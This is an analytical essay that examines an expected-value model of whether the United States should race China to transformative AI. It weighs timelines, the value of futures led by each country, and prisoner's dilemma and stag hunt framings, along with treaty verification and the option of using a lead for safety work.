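Mowshowitz (2026) is more cautious in *Quickly, There's No Time*, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people treat superintelligence in that year as the baseline when it is only a possibility. But without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to such a researcher had appeared by the end of 2028. He also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. All these dates are well before niplav's median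 of 2037.

Earlier dates for TAI do not change niplav's scores by themselves, but the reasons for expecting it so soon affect other inputs. If TAI is only a year or two away, unexpected events have less time to change who is ahead, so a nine-month lead counts for more, which favours racing. There is also less time to solve alignment, and Lifland and colleagues write that companies are not on track to align a superhuman researcher, which makes the 10% risk niplav assigns to an American victory look low. With a nine-month lead and linked dates, the break-even value for that risk rises from 16% to about 21%. A reader who accepts the earlier dates therefore has reason to reconsider both the lead and the risk, and may end up for or against racing.

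### How good a PRC-led future would be

Almost all of racing's advantage comes from the preference for American-led futures, so the strength of that preference deserves at least as much attention as the dates. If the values of both PRC-led futures rise by 0.07, to 0.87 after a race and 0.92 without one, racing loses its advantage. An American-led future would still be better than either, at 0.95.

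A much lower opinion of the PRC shifts the result strongly toward racing. If futures under the PRC are worth 0.40 after a race and 0.45 without one, racing scores 0.61 and not racing scores 0.38. Racing would then remain the better choice unless p(doom) after a US win exceeded 54%. Two people can therefore agree about the technical danger and still disagree about racing, because one of them fears Chinese rule much more.

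In a paper with two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms that govern it. The company has a commercial interest in staying ahead of Chinese competitors, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. One of niplav's commenters also attacked the more relaxed view. In reply to the Carthage argument, the commenter said we would probably notice if Carthage had won and then built a superhuman AI aligned to its values.

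On the other side, an EA Forum contributor argues that China wants Taiwan but shows none of the wider ambitions in the western Pacific that Japan had in the 1930s, and that it might even look after the world's safety better than the United States does. A LessWrong writer grants that Chinese dominance would probably make the world more authoritarian, but asks whether another country's dominance would make it less so.

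These arguments concern how the PRC behaves now or has behaved in the past. niplav's input is an average over futures in which a government controls a technology that no government has ever had. The arguments can move a reader's estimate up or down, but they can't determine it to within 0.07, the precision needed to decide the result.

### The charge of false precision

One commenter agreed that racing can be beneficial "across a wide family of possible futures", but thought the model's many arbitrary parameters showed that a numerical approach was futile. The commenter suggested ranking the outcomes instead. They supposed that committed pessimists would put shutting down AI development first, MAGIC far below it, and every other outcome equal to extinction, while enthusiasts for faster AI progress would put an American victory in a race first and MAGIC below extinction. Another commenter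 said that the pessimists' ranking was essentially their own.

niplav answered that an expected value requires both probabilities and values, and that the commenter was proposing to give only one of the two. As for false precision, niplav considered that debate finished, and doubted that the world is arranged so that people who try harder to estimate something become less accurate on average.

The commenter is right that four decimal places are too many for a score whose inputs are guesses, mostly rounded to the nearest 0.05. But the proposed alternative would not have answered niplav's question. niplav ranks MAGIC first, then an American-led future, then a PRC-led one without a race, then a PRC-led one after a race, and extinction last. Raising the value of the PRC-led future without a race from 0.85 to 0.90 leaves that ranking unchanged, but standing aside then beats racing by 0.765 to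 0.755.

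## What the model leaves out: China's response and other choices

In niplav's model, China is certain to build TAI if the United States doesn't race. One commenter thought this was wrong because each country's speed affects the other's, so there is a good chance that China slows down if the United States does. niplav called this a good point and could think of intermediate options, such as a slower American project that still has a better-than-even chance of finishing first, but didn't know how to model them.

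The commenter suggested giving the United States two chances of winning, one if it races and one if it doesn't. An American win after a race is worth 0.855, and a PRC win without a race 0.722. If s is the chance that a slower United States still wins, and its win is worth no more than one after a race, the two options tie when

s × 0.855 + (1 − s) × 0.722 = 0.7545

and s is about 24%. A slower project would probably also be safer. If it had a 5% risk of catastrophe instead of 10%, and led to a future worth 0.97 instead of 0.95, a 16% chance of winning would be enough. The threshold rises steeply if the two countries' arrival dates are linked. Racing with a one-year lead then scores 0.82, and a slower United States would have to win about 74% of the time to match it, again with outcomes no better than after a race.

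Sources disagree about whether China would slow down. *America First*, a newsletter article from mid-2026, says that Chinese companies seem to train their models partly on the output of American ones. If so, holding back public American models might slow both countries and preserve the American lead without a treaty. The article calls this speculation, and its evidence is mostly a few social media posts. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, expects the opposite. It argues that China gains most by speeding up while slowing everyone else, and that the Chinese Communist Party would make sure nobody in China obeyed an agreed limit. The two views are partly compatible, since China could try to speed up and still progress more slowly than before if it had less to copy.

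The same commenter had used Squiggle, a programming language for estimates with uncertain inputs, to build the rival model in which racing turned out to be bad. The commenter called it a rough draft, had not thought much about its construction, and warned that it might contain "unfair built-in assumptions". It is therefore weak evidence against niplav's result, but it shows that a similar method can give the opposite answer.

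### The prisoner's dilemma objection

Another commenter thought game theory was the model's biggest omission. If both governments believe the world would be better off with slower AI, the commenter argued, they are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both prefer slowing down together to racing each other.

The commenter called niplav's method a "naive CDT-ish expected-utility calculation" that gives the wrong answer in a mirrored prisoner's dilemma, where both players reason identically and so make the same choice. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent picks the act with the best causal consequences and treats whatever it can't influence as fixed. Both players therefore defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Some rival theories recommend cooperation.

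Someone replied that a supporter of causal decision theory can still see why unconditional defection is a bad policy when the other side watches and responds. The race is unlikely to be a single, simultaneous choice, and the American and Chinese governments are not close copies of each other. This seems right, and the case for cooperation is stronger if it rests on how China would respond.

Commenters then discussed repeated games. If both players know how many rounds there will be, both defect in the last round because they have no future cooperation to lose. Knowing this, they also have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. If another round is always likely enough, however, the threat of retaliation can keep both sides cooperating. One commenter warned that this is a strong condition, because the chance of another round must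 never fall below some minimum, perhaps 20%, however long the game has lasted. Another replied that the argument for defecting in every round is weak for real opponents, because a player who expects the other side to reciprocate may do best to cooperate even when the number of rounds is fixed.

niplav accepted the objection, admitted to not knowing how to model such considerations quantitatively, and had left them out "to my regret". Adding them would take more than another formula. The model scores each future by its value for everyone, whereas a game needs a separate set of payoffs for each government. Two governments that both ranked futures by niplav's scores would want the same outcomes and would have no prisoner's dilemma to escape.

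### A model in which both countries choose

Abraham, Kavner and Moon built a small model of this kind for the research organisation RAND in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Two countries choose at the same time between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will build AGI. That country receives A and the other receives B. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which stands for catastrophic risks such as losing control of the system. When both choose the same strategy, each has a 50% chance of building AGI. When only one accelerates, the slower country has a smaller chance, x.

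Accelerating raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x, whatever the other does, so it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B). If the rival is already accelerating, both countries will incur c anyway, so joining in is always worthwhile. If the rival is holding back, accelerating is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds c. A gain larger than c makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Otherwise, it is a coordination game, in which each side's best choice is to do what it expects the other to do.

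Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.2. The gain from accelerating is then 0.3 × 60 = 18. The table shows the payoffs to the United States when the cost is below 18 and when it is above 18.

| Choices | US payoff if c = 10 | US payoff if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both baseline | 70 | 70 |
| Only the US accelerates | 78 | 58 |
| Both accelerate | 60 | 40 |
| Only the PRC accelerates | 42 | 22 |

With a cost of 10, the United States does better by accelerating whatever the PRC does. It gets 78 instead of 70 if the PRC is cautious, and 60 instead of 42 if the PRC accelerates. The PRC faces the same payoffs, so both accelerate and get 60, although both would get 70 if they were cautious. With a cost of 30, accelerating against a cautious rival lowers a country's payoff from 70 to 58, so mutual caution is stable. Mutual acceleration is stable too, because a country that held back alone would get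 only 22.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. In the example with a cost of 10, suppose both countries promise to stay at the baseline, but to accelerate permanently if the other ever accelerates. Suppose also that progress short of AGI gives the same payoff under either strategy. A country that breaks the promise has an expected payoff of 78 if AGI arrives in that round, and 60 if it doesn't, because the rival retaliates. Keeping the promise gives 70. By hand calculation, breaking the promise therefore lowers a country's expected payoff if the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below 10/18, or about 56%. A round lasts as long as it takes the rival to notice and respond, so slow detection or very fast progress can break an agreement that would otherwise hold.

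The model is deliberately simple. It assumes that one accelerating country creates all the danger and a second adds none, which favours racing. If the second country added more than 18 to the shared loss in the example, it would do better to hold back, even against an accelerating rival. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the limitations, along with the assumption that both governments see the same risks and rewards.

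### When the danger turns the race into a stag hunt

Companies and governments may be racing even though it isn't in their interest. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares them to cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, with no idea whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* adds that a country can beat its rival in a race and still be worse off than if it had never raced. niplav's model allows for this, because it compares racing with another American policy instead of comparing the United States with China.

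A philosophy teacher took the argument further in August 2026, in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. According to this post, a high enough p(doom) makes the race a stag hunt, a coordination game named after hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Let W be the value of winning with an aligned AI, D the (negative) value of doom, and q the chance that the winner loses control. Losing to a rival's aligned AI is worth −W. The payoffs are then:

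- If neither side builds, both get 0.
- If one side builds alone, it gets (1 − q)W + qD, and the other side gets −(1 − q)W + qD.
- If both build, each gets qD on average, because winning and losing are equally likely and cancel out.

Building alone is better than mutual restraint if (1 − q)W is greater than q|D|, or equivalently if q is less than W/(W + |D|). The race is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt above it. The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if doom is 99 times as bad.

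The post was partly a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence couldn't work for AGI unless p(doom) was "well north of 50%", because a country that refrained while its rival secretly built an aligned AI would have lost, with no way to retaliate. But the model's threshold doesn't depend on the value of losing, which matters only when the other side is building. In that case, building is the better choice at any q below 1. So a government that was sure its rival was racing would race too, even at a 90% chance of doom. This is why the post calls verification and assurance the hard part.

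The derivation assumes that the first superintelligence determines the outcome, so only the winner's alignment matters, and that q is the same whether one side builds or both do. The second assumption is doubtful, because races are supposed to be dangerous because they make people hurry. The threshold applies to a country building alone. If racing carried a 15% risk but a lone builder could reduce it to 8% by working more carefully, a threshold of 10% would still leave the two sides in a prisoner's dilemma.

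Much also depends on the value of a world in which nobody builds TAI, an outcome niplav never scored. If its score is N, an American victory gains 0.95 − N and extinction loses N, so doom is nine times as bad as winning is good when N is 0.855. But if a permanent ban ruled out settling the universe, where niplav sees most of the future's value, N might be only 0.3, and the threshold would rise to 68%. A temporary pause could deserve a much higher score, since it leaves open the chance of building TAI safely later. In niplav's model, any world without TAI that scores above 0.7545 is better than racing.

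Katzke and Futerman (2025) reach a similar conclusion and call the situation a trust dilemma. They start from two beliefs that might lead the United States to race, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally and put survival first. They argue that on these assumptions a race makes war between great powers more likely, raises the risk of losing control of the AI and undermines liberal democracy, so both sides have reason to prefer cooperation if they can trust each other.

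### Racing only if talks fail

One commenter, an advocate of an international project, objected that niplav had treated advocacy and racing as alternatives. The commenter didn't want any country to pause while its opponent carried on. They thought a unilateral pause might make a treaty less likely, because China would have less reason to cooperate if it knew that the United States would not compete in response. Another commenter guessed that most supporters of a pause would want to lift it if China refused to join. niplav replied that the people who had been explicit about this seemed mostly to favour stopping unilaterally, but was willing to reconsider.

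The change matters a great deal to the calculation. niplav's claim that advocacy is worthwhile at a 20% chance of success depends on the United States standing aside when it fails. If it races instead, and the attempt costs nothing, advocacy with a chance of success q scores

q × 0.98 + (1 − q) × 0.7545 = 0.7545 + 0.2255q

which is higher than racing for any q above zero. The talks could even do some damage and still be worthwhile. With a 10% chance of success, they would break even if failure left the United States winning about 42% of races instead of 53%.

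A pause during the talks would shorten the American lead. Suppose that the arrival dates are linked, the United States starts a year ahead, and the PRC continues at full speed during the pause. By a hand calculation, a three-month pause is then worthwhile if it has at least an 8% chance of bringing the PRC into MAGIC. The minimum chance is 17% for a six-month pause and 32% for a full year. If Chinese progress does depend on American models, the pause would shorten the lead by less and these minimums would be lower.

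Support for a coordinated slowdown has grown since niplav wrote. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They want Washington to back an international framework that could slow development, and Fortune (2026) reports that they also want tools to verify a slowdown. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

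niplav's main worry about a treaty was secret defection. In reply to the advocate of an international project, niplav sketched a model with four outcomes: both countries join MAGIC and keep their word, the PRC secretly defects, the United States secretly defects, or they fail to agree and race. niplav didn't build it, because in such games a small change in the payoffs can change the solution drastically.

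A rough calculation suggests that an agreement can be worth signing even with a substantial risk of Chinese cheating. If the PRC broke the agreement, built TAI first and produced an outcome worth 0.64, as after a race, the agreement would still be better than racing unless the chance of this exceeded 66%. If a secret project were so reckless that its outcome was worth only 0.4, that threshold would fall to 39%.

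The commenter thought cheating unlikely if everyone could track the supply of computing hardware and the shared project controlled nearly all of it. niplav was less confident, because researchers may find better methods that need less computation or different hardware, which a cheater could use. Part of the training may also become possible across many separate machines, and the chips that countries already own would then matter more.

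One commenter made a more forceful proposal, that the United States promise not to build AGI itself and threaten conventional military escalation if China didn't slow down. The commenter admitted this seemed politically difficult, but thought it could become plausible as the danger became more obvious. If a successful threat led to an outcome as good as MAGIC and a failed one left China to build TAI alone, the threat would need about a 12.5% chance of success to match racing, the same as peaceful advocacy without a fallback. A 5% chance of starting a war as bad as extinction would raise the required chance of success to 26%. Most wars would be far less bad than extinction, but they could also destroy the trust a later agreement would need.

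### Using a lead for safety

The United States could also race less aggressively. One commenter argued that a country well ahead of its rival does not need to finish as fast as possible, and would do better to use its lead to reduce risks. niplav agreed, and suggested that shorter timelines and a wider gap between the two countries could reverse the model's result.

In the model's equations, a wider gap only increases the number of American wins, which raises the score for racing. It doesn't make those wins safer, because an American victory carries a 10% risk of catastrophe whether the PRC is a week or three years behind. niplav's suggestion makes more sense if a wide lead lets the United States slow down and still win, which the model doesn't allow for.

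Linking the two countries' arrival dates makes it possible to estimate the value of using a lead for safety work. If the United States takes six months for this work while China continues as before, a two-year lead makes the delay worthwhile if it reduces the risk of an American-built catastrophe from 10% to at least as low as 8.9%. With a one-year lead, the risk has to fall to 5.1%. With no lead, even removing the risk entirely would not make up for the reduced chance of an American victory. Astral Codex Ten infers a lead of one to two years from the American advantage in computing power, which would leave some room for caution, provided that China can't steal the results.

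An article on the legal and security site Lawfare argues that the two countries should race less if they are even. niplav's numbers support the opposite conclusion for the United States acting alone, because a country with no lead would fall behind if it slowed down by itself. They support the article's advice if both countries slow down together. An even race has a value of 0.75, compared with 0.85 for a race with a two-year American lead, so the United States has more to gain from an agreement when it has no lead to give up.
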